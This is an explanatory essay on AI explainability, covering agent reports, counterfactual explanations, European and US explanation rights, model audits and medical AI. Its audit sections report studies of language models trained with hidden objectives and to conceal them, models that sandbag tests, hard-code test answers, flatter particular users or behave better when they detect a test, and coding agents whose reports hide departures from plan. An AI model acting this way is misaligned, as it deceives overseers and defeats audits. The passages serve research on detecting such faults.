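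Many users read only the agent's final report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports, which the agent writes, with logs that the surrounding software records automatically. It covered 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, measured by the types of action taken.

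A report that listed every file the agent opened would be useless, so a short report is not necessarily a bad one. But reports covered no larger a share of the work when a developer later had to correct it. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. A developer who had approved the plan would therefore be least likely to learn of a change when the change was large. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how many statements in the reports were false. The language model they used to check the statements accepted 37 of 63 that a human reader of the same log had rejected.

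One alternative is to involve the user while the agent works. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that divides its work into small steps, records each decision in the spreadsheet's cells, and lets the user step in at any point. Sixteen people used both this agent and an ordinary one. With this agent, they caught errors they would have missed in a review afterwards, understood the task better, and felt that the result was partly their own.

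This takes time that users may have hoped to save. Eight of the twelve people in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to do other work while the agent ran and check the result later. An agent could interrupt users only before actions they cannot undo, such as deleting a folder, and only about 0.3% of the actions in the coding sessions appeared to be irreversible. But an agent can miscalculate the price of an aquarium pass without taking any such action, so it would not interrupt the user before presenting the wrong answer.

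## What explanation is owed to people affected by a decision?

A loan officer who doubts an AI system's advice can ignore it, but the applicant can't, and usually learns of the decision from a letter written by the organisation that made it. Whether the letter explains enough depends on what the applicant wants to do with the explanation.

### Four purposes of an affected person

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that explaining an automated decision should help the person affected understand it, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result from the current model. A fourth purpose, which is harder to define, is to treat the person as someone the institution owes reasons to. People may want this even if they accept the decision and never intend to apply again.

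| What the person wants | What the explanation must contain | What else the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| To understand the decision | The facts that counted, and how, in plain words | Some assurance that the explanation is faithful |
| To contest it | All the data used, including entries that may be wrong | Someone with the power to reverse the decision |
| To get a different result next time | A change within their power, and how large it must be | A model that will still give the promised answer |
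| To be treated as someone owed reasons | Why those facts should count | Somebody who will listen and answer for the decision |

An explanation can meet one of these needs without meeting another. Suppose a lender's model marks down everyone in a certain postcode. An applicant who learns this understands the refusal and could, in principle, move house to get a loan. But they still haven't been told why their neighbours' debts should count against them. They would need the kind of justification Muralidharan and Savulescu ask for, such as repayment figures they could dispute.

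### Counterfactuals as a remedy

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues identified four obstacles to explaining a system's inner workings to the public. European law contained no binding right to such an explanation, and any such right would have covered few decisions. Complex models are hard to explain to lay people. Companies also want to keep trade secrets, protect other people's privacy and stop applicants from gaming the system.

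Counterfactual explanations describe how a decision depends on facts about the person, without explaining what happens inside the model. For example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 might be told that they were refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. All other inputs stay the same, and ideally the change is the smallest that would alter the decision.

The idea comes from philosophers' work on knowledge, particularly on whether someone would still hold a belief if the facts were different. Wachter and colleagues imagine a person who trusts people more if they are Capricorns. "I would not trust you if you were a Leo" would be a true explanation of that person's attitude, although star signs have nothing to do with honesty. A lender can likewise produce counterfactuals without knowing what causes people to default, so a counterfactual cannot show that the lender's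 rule is sensible.

Somebody also has to decide how to measure which change is smallest. Suppose an applicant could get the loan with either £15,000 more income or £4,000 less debt. A program might divide each change by how much applicants typically differ in income or debt. If that is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt, the changes measure 1.5 and 2, so the program recommends a higher income, even though the applicant might find it much easier to pay off £4,000 of debt. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open and often prefer to give several counterfactuals, chosen partly for what the person can change.

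They want organisations to give these explanations for all automated decisions, favourable or not, even if a person was also involved or the effects were minor. A successful loan applicant has nothing to contest, but might like to know that the lender would have refused them if their income had been £500 lower.

### Advice that people cannot use

The usual objection to counterfactual explanations is that the change they suggest may not be feasible. Nobody can become younger, and few people can raise their income by half. A lender can set its software to leave inputs such as age out of its explanations, but then an older applicant will not learn that age counted against them. Although the applicant cannot change their age, they may need that information to contest the decision.

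Changing one factor can also change another. Someone who moves to a new employer for a higher salary starts again at zero years in the job. For the applicant in the earlier example, earning an extra 10,000 euros this way would lower the score from 8 to 7. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such changes together, for instance a new income with a new career, so that the explanation describes a situation that could occur.

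The advice can also go out of date. By the time the applicant earns £45,000, the lender may have retrained its model and require £48,000. Wachter and colleagues meant only to describe what would satisfy the current model. A lender could take on this risk itself by promising to honour its advice for a year. It would then sometimes have to lend to people whom its newer model rates as likely to default. The newer model may be right, because people can change an input without becoming more likely to repay.

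The smallest change that would have reversed a decision may be the wrong one to report to someone who wants to contest it. Suppose a credit file wrongly records a default, and the applicant would have been approved either without the default or with a slightly higher income. If the rejection letter mentions only the income, which was recorded correctly, the applicant won't learn about the error from it. Applicants therefore also need to see the data used in the decision.

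### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require organisations that obtain personal data to tell people about certain automated decision-making, including "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences. Article 15 entitles people to request the same information, along with their own data.

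Article 22 covers decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A person has a right not to be subject to such a decision unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

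Only recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, and recitals are not binding on their own. People argued for years about whether the right existed, until the Court of Justice of the EU addressed the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated CK's credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave CK a score indicating very good credit, which contradicted the reason for the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court found this information insufficient, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already met its duty to provide information.

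CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check all this.

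The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" under Article 15, mainly so that they can contest the decision. But it did not adopt the expert's approach. However complex its system, the organisation has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, adds that they should understand how it used them. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the national court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed.

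The ruling also requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference between the good score it gave CK and the assessment that led to the refusal. CK noticed a problem only because the two were inconsistent. If the company had sent a low score with a plausible but false explanation, CK would have had no reason to suspect anything. The Vienna court had thought the right would be useless if companies could give incorrect information unchecked.

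Companies can still object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. They must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. In some cases, a judge may therefore read the formula while the applicant gets a summary.

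CK's case also raises the question of who made the decision, since the phone operator refused the contract and Dun & Bradstreet only supplied a score. The Court of Justice had dealt with this question in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. A loan decision may still fall outside Article 22 if the loan officer treats the score as one of several considerations.

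The European Commission has proposed changing these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, objects that the proposal would loosen the general ban on fully automated decisions and reduce what organisations must tell people. A draft compromise between member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They still had to negotiate the final text with the other EU institutions, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing articles apply until a new law replaces them.

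### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation, which applies even if the decision was not fully automated. Under the current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a "high-risk" system played in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation must have based the decision on the system's output, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants.

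A bank could thus owe an explanation even if a loan officer made the final choice. The officer's own reasons matter too, because the article covers the main elements of the decision as well as the system's output. If the officer refused the loan mainly because of something the applicant said at the interview, a SHAP chart of the score would leave out the main reason. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR would still govern a case like CK's.

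Article 86 has no starting date of its own, so it falls under the AI Act's general date of 2 August 2026, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* still gives. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, but it did not change the wording of Article 86. When the delay was still a proposal, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained that Article 86 may formally apply but has no practical effect while no system legally counts as high-risk. On that reading, nobody can use the right until December 2027.

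Some people may have to wait longer, because the Act will cover systems already in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. On this wording, a bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged might never owe an explanation under Article 86.

Lawyers also disagree about how much such provisions require. The consumer federation BEUC (2026), which had campaigned for the right, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article itself does not mention challenging a decision, and it gives no right to human review like the one in Article 22.

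### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused, or at least that they may ask why. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant fell short of its qualifying score or internal standards. Because Congress wrote the duty to give reasons into the Act, a regulator cannot abolish it by changing its guidance.

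It also applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so lenders cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. But it covers only credit, while the European rules also cover areas such as employment.

A lender's notice usually gives no more than four reasons, often from a standard list, such as card balances that are too high compared with credit limits. These reasons resemble a short feature attribution. Someone with no card debt will see that there has been a mistake, and others learn what to improve. But the lender does not have to state how far the balances must fall, as a counterfactual would, or why it considers high balances a bad sign.

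France requires more of its public bodies. Under a 2016 law, they must tell citizens who ask how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it used, where the data came from and how it weighted them in the citizen's case. There are exceptions for matters such as national defence. Like the American rule, the law also covers decisions an official made with an algorithm's help.

### Evidence on contesting and fairness

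The belief that explanations help people contest decisions has rested more on legal argument than on experiments. Few of the publications that Langer and colleagues reviewed had tested whether explanations improve fairness. Workshop participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* wanted explanations so they could appeal, but this does not show that their appeals would succeed.

To test directly whether explanations help people recognise errors, researchers could plant errors in some people's files and count who appeals. Suppose that without explanations, 30% of people appeal, whether they were refused wrongly or correctly. If explanations raised the figure to 60% for wrongly refused people and lowered it to 20% for correctly refused people, they would have helped people recognise errors. If both figures rose to 50%, explanations would only have encouraged appeals in general. If both fell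 to 10%, explanations would have persuaded people to accept refusals, right or wrong. The last outcome is a serious possibility, since explanations have often made users more willing to accept an AI's wrong answers.

Asking people whether a decision seems fair is a poor substitute for such a test. The lender in the earlier example, which refused three times as many women as men, could have given every person it refused a correct and reasonable-sounding explanation. If these explanations raised the women's ratings of fairness, they would have made the problem harder to find.

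### Who carries the burden

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation is probably the wrong remedy, because people harmed by an automated decision want action more than an explanation. The right also leaves them to find out that a system was involved, request the explanation, understand it, spot the fault and appeal.

Many people will give up before they get a wrong decision corrected. Suppose a lender's software mixes up people with similar names and wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants. If half of them ask for an explanation, half of those spot the error, half of those appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, 100 people get their loans. The other 900 don't, and the software will go on mixing up applicants. Those who give up are likely to be the people with the least time, money or confidence.

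CK kept pursuing the case, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed too little. A national court still had to settle the dispute, because the Court of Justice only interprets EU law.

The best reply to this criticism is that one person's case can change the rules for many others. CK's dispute over 10 euros a month produced an interpretation that binds courts throughout the EU, and companies can no longer rely on a national law that automatically puts trade secrets first. People can also act together. Turki (2026) notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend workers' rights. A manual for businesses on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, points out that affected people often need an explanation before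 they can claim compensation or go to court.

Lawmakers could also lighten the burden on affected people by requiring organisations to explain every automated decision, as Wachter and colleagues propose. Article 15 of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act help only people who ask. A duty to give specific reasons may improve even decisions that nobody contests, because a lender has to work out its reasons before it can state them, and may notice that some are bad.

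None of this would bring the unequal refusal rates to light, because each refused woman would still learn only about her own application.

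## What can auditors and regulators learn from explanations?

An auditor examines all of a bank's loan applications together, and may work in another department of the bank, for an outside firm or for a public authority. While a loan officer wants to know whether to follow one recommendation, an auditor wants to know whether the bank should use the system at all, and under what conditions.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, set regulators apart from other audiences because regulators protect the people who use a system or live with its decisions, but are not among those people themselves. Their list also includes accident investigators, courts, and insurers, who sometimes impose stricter standards than the regulator does. All of them must defend their conclusions to others, so they need evidence that can be checked. They also get much of their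 information from a company that wants a good result. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that whoever supplies an explanation can make it misleading.

### Four questions and the evidence for them

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system work? | Predictions compared with what later happened | A reason to suspect a shortcut or bad data |
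| Is it fair? | Refusal and error rates for each group | A clue to which input causes a difference |
| Is it lawful? | Documents, data records and letters to customers | A check on whether the letters give the real reasons |
| Who answers for it? | Records of who chose the data and approved the model | Very little |

An auditor checking for fairness starts with the refusal rates. In the earlier example, the lender refused 300 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men. To find the cause, the auditor could use a counterfactual for the whole population instead of a single applicant, running all 2,000 applications again with everyone's time in the job set to four years. Everyone would then pass, so time in the job accounts for the whole difference.

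Such a comparison requires data on the groups, but a bank, for example, may not hold any on ethnic origin. A July 2026 regulation of the European Parliament and Council of the EU addressed part of this problem. In exceptional cases, EU law already allowed companies that develop high-risk systems to process especially sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The regulation extended this permission to organisations that use such systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems.

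To check whether a lender's refusal letters are lawful, an auditor with access to the model can test the reasons they give, which a refused applicant can't do. If a letter gives high card balances as the reason, the auditor can lower the balances in that file and run the model again. If the score barely changes, the letter gave the wrong reason. Repeating this for 200 letters would show how often the lender misinforms applicants, including those who never thought of complaining.

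Explanations of a model help least with determining who is responsible for it. As McDermid and colleagues point out, people chose the training data and decided which errors to tolerate, so an auditor who wants a justification has to question those people.

### How American banks review their models

For fifteen years, the main American guidance on reviewing bank models was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

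It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. A formula fitted to repayment records could meet this definition, but a scoring formula that a manager made up probably would not, however many people it affected. A review of a machine-learning model that predicts defaults might go as follows.

1. The developers write down what the model is for and test it on loans they did not use in training, including more recent ones.
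2. Reviewers examine its *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether the data, assumptions and design make sense. Where theory is of little help, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. A SHAP chart might show, for instance, that the hour of the application strongly affects the score, and the reviewers would ask why.
3. They compare predictions with results. If the model predicted 200 defaults among 5,000 borrowers and 320 occurred, it underestimates the risk, however sensible its explanations look.
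4. After approval, staff keep checking the model, because customers and the economy change. They may adjust it, rebuild it or limit its use.

Explanations are thus one option within one step. That limited role seems about right, since data scientists who had such charts overlooked many planted faults. The comparison in the third step is harder to misread, but it covers only the applicants the bank accepted.

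Critical analysis by people who can get the model changed, which the guidance calls "effective challenge", is more important than any single method. These reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. A reviewer who understands every chart but reports to the model's developer may lack independence and standing. Internal auditors, where they take part, generally check that this process is rigorous instead of repeating it.

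Many banks buy models from suppliers who keep the code, data or method secret. Under the guidance, a bank should still understand a bought model's design and the data behind it, and monitor its results. A supplier's attribution chart might help, but the bank can monitor results without the supplier by comparing predictions with its own records.

The guidance has large gaps. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so each bank has to decide how to control tools such as a chatbot that advises loan officers. It also isn't binding. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance defines model risk as the danger of adverse financial consequences, so it focuses mainly on the bank's losses. The duty not to discriminate against applicants comes from laws such as the Equal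 Credit Opportunity Act.

### What European authorities may see

Under the EU's AI Act, the organisations that use a high-risk system and the authorities that supervise it receive different information. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the developer must make the system transparent enough for the user organisation to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, expected accuracy and known risks and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups.

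Developers must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". This wording does not seem to require any particular explanation method, and a developer might satisfy it with clear instructions and a readable score. A bank that has bought a credit model may find accuracy figures for each group more useful than a chart for each applicant.

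Authorities can ask for more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 21* page, the developer must give them, on a reasoned request, everything needed to show that a system meets the rules. This duty and the one in Article 13 start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, authorities also get full access to the documentation and to the training and testing data, as far as their tasks require it. For banks, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. Authorities can demand source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and if tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents have proved insufficient. Starting with the data and documents suits machine learning, because the source code does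 not contain the rules a model has learned, and the data may reveal more than the code about prejudice in old loan decisions.

The July 2026 regulation also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain this documentation through the supervising authority. An equality body could investigate the lender's refusal rates without waiting for a woman who was refused a loan to suspect discrimination.

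The same regulation strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises certain AI systems directly. The office can order companies to provide access to those systems and "explanations relating to" them. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records and ask staff for spoken or written explanations. Companies that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information face fines. These explanations come from people who may be held responsible for them, which fits what McDermid and colleagues say about responsibility. The risk of a fine also gives a company some reason to be accurate, which it lacks when it writes to a customer who can't check the explanation.

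Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to demand information about these models as the foundation of enforcement. The office can test a model itself if that information is insufficient or if the model may pose risks across the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can also appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

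This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page. The detailed procedure took effect eight days later, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that a draft of that procedure covered the model's parameters and the computers that run it, as well as the code.

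### Is it enough to ask the system questions?

Casper and colleagues argue that the form of access largely determines what an audit can find. With *black-box* access, an auditor sends inputs to the system and reads the outputs. *White-box* access also lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters and internal activity and train it further. *Outside-the-box* access covers material around the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. As of early 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied on black-box access and a few documents.

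An auditor who tests an AI system by asking it questions can find faults but can't prove that there are none. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 10,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. So the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than that. But at a million requests a day, that rate would mean 300 harmful answers daily. The calculation also assumes that future requests resemble the sample, but someone trying to misuse the chatbot will choose unusual ones.

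Auditors with access to a model's internals can use the network's own calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, which is often far more efficient than guessing. They can also train the model on a few new examples to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. Studying the parts of a system separately can show whether a chatbot refuses a request because the model declines or because a filter blocks the answer. The two look the same from outside, but the difference matters if the company later sells the model without the filter.

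Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservatives or liberals. Asking it questions can only produce examples that look biased or unbiased. But if the auditor finds no classifier that can predict the user's stated politics from the model's internal activity, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to those politics. This would be stronger evidence than many balanced answers, though the search may have failed only because the classifiers were poor. Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are imperfect.

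Auditors can use documents and data to find faults that they would not easily find through questions or interpretability. Researchers who audited widely used training data found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked. Documents can also show auditors which tests the developer has already run, so they can spend their time on different ones.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of questioning the system, and treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides evidence about the specific system under review. Black-box access works for any kind of model, carries less risk than stronger access, and shows how the system would behave. An auditor can also repeat a question many times with one detail changed. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access. The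 two positions are compatible, and to check the lender's refusal rates, an auditor may need no access to the model beyond running applications through it.

Companies object that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run tests on the company's own computers without copying the parameters, or work in a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors routinely sign confidentiality agreements. Some auditors would presumably still leak something, but employees might too, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

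A shallow audit can also do harm if the public takes it for a thorough one. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to publish what access they had and which methods they used. Readers could then tell whether a clean report was based on a week of questions or on the model, its data and interviews with its developers.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers have tested auditing methods by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues studied a language model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams searched the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

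The tools in that study included two ways to bypass the model's trained behavior as an assistant. One has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The other gives it plain text to continue, without a conversation. Either method may elicit information that the model learned to withhold only when answering as an assistant.

Teams did worse in a second game from 2025, in which they had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Black-box access was not enough to find these models. Such games are slow to repeat because teams that know the answer can't play again.

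Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained in each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to stop the models from confessing. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses at the behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

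| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus messages the model wrote as the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus control of the reply's opening words | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a change to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, another AI model wrote a wide range of inputs for the agent. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. These three set-ups don't need access to the model's internals, but they would not be available through an ordinary chat window.

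Interpretability tools helped on some models and hurt on others. The five tools that used internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models given the stronger training. An auditor of a real model would not know which kind it was.

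One of the models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts when it could only talk to the model, and in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. With either of two techniques that don't use internal activity, it succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else. None of the interpretability tools helped the agent discover this. But when the model wrote messages as the user, it kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies.

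A tool could also display the right evidence without the agent understanding it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Models altered to make them honest often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

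These results weaken the idea that access to internals automatically makes an audit better. They don't refute Casper and colleagues, whose strongest claim is that such access helps show that a fault is absent. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment could not test whether the agent would correctly clear a model without one. The scoring was also generous by a regulator's standards, since an auditor who accused a company of ten faults and was right about only one would soon lose credibility.

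The planted behaviours may also differ from accidental faults. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant such behaviours changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make the behaviours easier to find. An auditor can look for these changes by comparing the model with an earlier version, as Shone and Dunlap did, so outside auditors may benefit most from access to that earlier version.

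### When a model suspects a test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box audit results as guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. This is nearly true for a credit model, which calculates the same score whoever submits the application. But a language model responds to the whole conversation, and an artificial scenario may contain signs that it is a test. If the model behaves better when it detects those signs, its good behaviour in the audit is weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users.

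A hypothetical example shows how much weaker a test's evidence can become when models recognise the test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and that a test catches 90 of them. Of the 910 models that pass, 10 are faulty, or about 1%. Now suppose that 80 of the 100 faulty models recognise the test and behave well. The test catches 18 of the other 20, so 82 of the 982 models that pass are faulty, or about 8%. Since 10% of the models were faulty before the test, passing it is now almost no evidence that a model is free of the fault.

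More questions of the same kind would not help, because the same models would recognise those too. An auditor could make the test more realistic or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test. Researchers have also tried changing such models' internal activity to make them act as they would in ordinary use. But the false confessions in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment suggest that a model altered in this way may show faults that the original lacks.

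Records of real use avoid part of the problem, because they contain no test for the model to recognise. Like a bank's comparison of its predictions with actual defaults, they become available only after people have used the system. An auditor who has to approve a model before its release must therefore rely on tests, documents and whatever they can learn from the model's internals.

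## Is an explanation needed if the system is reliable?

An auditor with good tests and records may be able to show that a system is right nearly all the time. Several philosophers and medical researchers think this is enough, and that demanding an explanation as well is a mistake.

### Medicines that nobody can explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London compared opaque AI with medicines, an argument that *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) sets out. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. They rely on trials that compare patients who got the drug with patients who did not. Theory has sometimes been a worse guide. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this made cancer less likely to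 return, until trials showed that they were wrong. On London's view, a hospital should likewise choose an AI system by how well it performs, because choosing a simpler model that misses more tumours would harm patients.

The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk can also support London's view. It correctly predicted how patients fared under their usual treatment, and would have done harm only if a hospital had used it to decide whom to treat. On this reading, the remedy is to use each model only for the task it has been tested on.

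Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) also prioritise testing over explanations of single cases. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour. But a doctor looking at one patient often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense, and relies on intuition instead. The experiments on users' decisions mostly support this. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of systems that advise clinicians, adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. A doctor who reads that a low laboratory value raised a patient's risk score might try to correct the value, although it may only be a sign of the illness.

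The comparison with medicines has a weak point, however. Buijsman observes that a doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why they prescribed it, for instance because it helped patients with similar symptoms. Unlike lithium, a system that makes diagnoses is making decisions, and people normally expect reasons for those. Cinà and colleagues suggest radiography machines as a closer comparison. Only specialists may operate them, and they have to know something about how the machines work in order to control their failures.

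Much of London's argument holds despite these replies. For a patient who wants the right diagnosis, evidence that the system is usually right is more useful than an account of how it works. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations cannot replace trials, but they think explanations can make trials less wasteful. Trials are slow and expensive, and a developer who sees that a model relies on something clinically implausible can discard the model before the trial starts.

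### Other ways to the same ends

Krishnan argues more broadly in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified belief or the absence of discrimination, and can often get that in another way. On this view, treating opacity as the problem confuses one possible solution, interpretability, with the problem it is meant to solve.

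Buijsman goes through the aims Krishnan discusses. To address discrimination, Krishnan recommends examining a system's outcomes and training data, and Buijsman largely agrees. The earlier loan example supports this approach, since the auditor found the unequal treatment of women by counting refusals.

Krishnan appeals to *reliabilism*, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can say why. This standard suits a hospital manager choosing between two systems better than a doctor treating one patient, because a system can be reliable in general but perform poorly on a particular case.

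When a doctor and a system agree, they are more likely to be right if their errors are independent. Suppose each is right about 80% of patients, on a question with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, that figure is only 80%. Krishnan points out that people can find out which indicators a system tracks by testing it and examining its training data, without following its calculations. Knowing those indicators helps to show how independent the system's errors are of the doctor's.

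But when the doctor and the system disagree, each is equally likely to be right, given these figures. Buijsman doubts that a list of indicators would settle the disagreement, especially if both used the same ones. Two doctors in this position would ask each other for their reasons.

Robbins, whom Buijsman also discusses, thinks such reasons would make the system redundant. On this view, an explanation helps only someone who knows which considerations are acceptable, and that person could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. This argument fails because people can judge reasons that they could never turn into rules. A passenger may know that a driver braked for a bad reason without knowing how to write a program that drives.

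### New cases and single cases

A system's record of success covers past cases. Suppose a hospital tests a system on 1,000 patients and it gives the correct answer for 950 of them. It is correct for 882 of the 900 patients with a common form of the disease, or 98%, but for only 68 of the 100 with a rare form. At a second hospital, where half the patients have the rare form, the same system would be correct 83% of the time.

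Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine matters mainly insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new cases, or harder for clinicians and machines to decide well together.

More testing can deal with part of the problem. The first hospital could report its results separately for each form of the disease, and software could flag patients who differ from those in the training data. Neither step requires an explanation, though the first works only if somebody thought to record the form. Buijsman objects that a warning about an unusual patient doesn't show whether the system is handling that patient sensibly, and that more insight into its processing might. Whether such insight helps people catch more mistakes is partly an empirical question, as Buijsman says, and the results so far have usually been disappointing.

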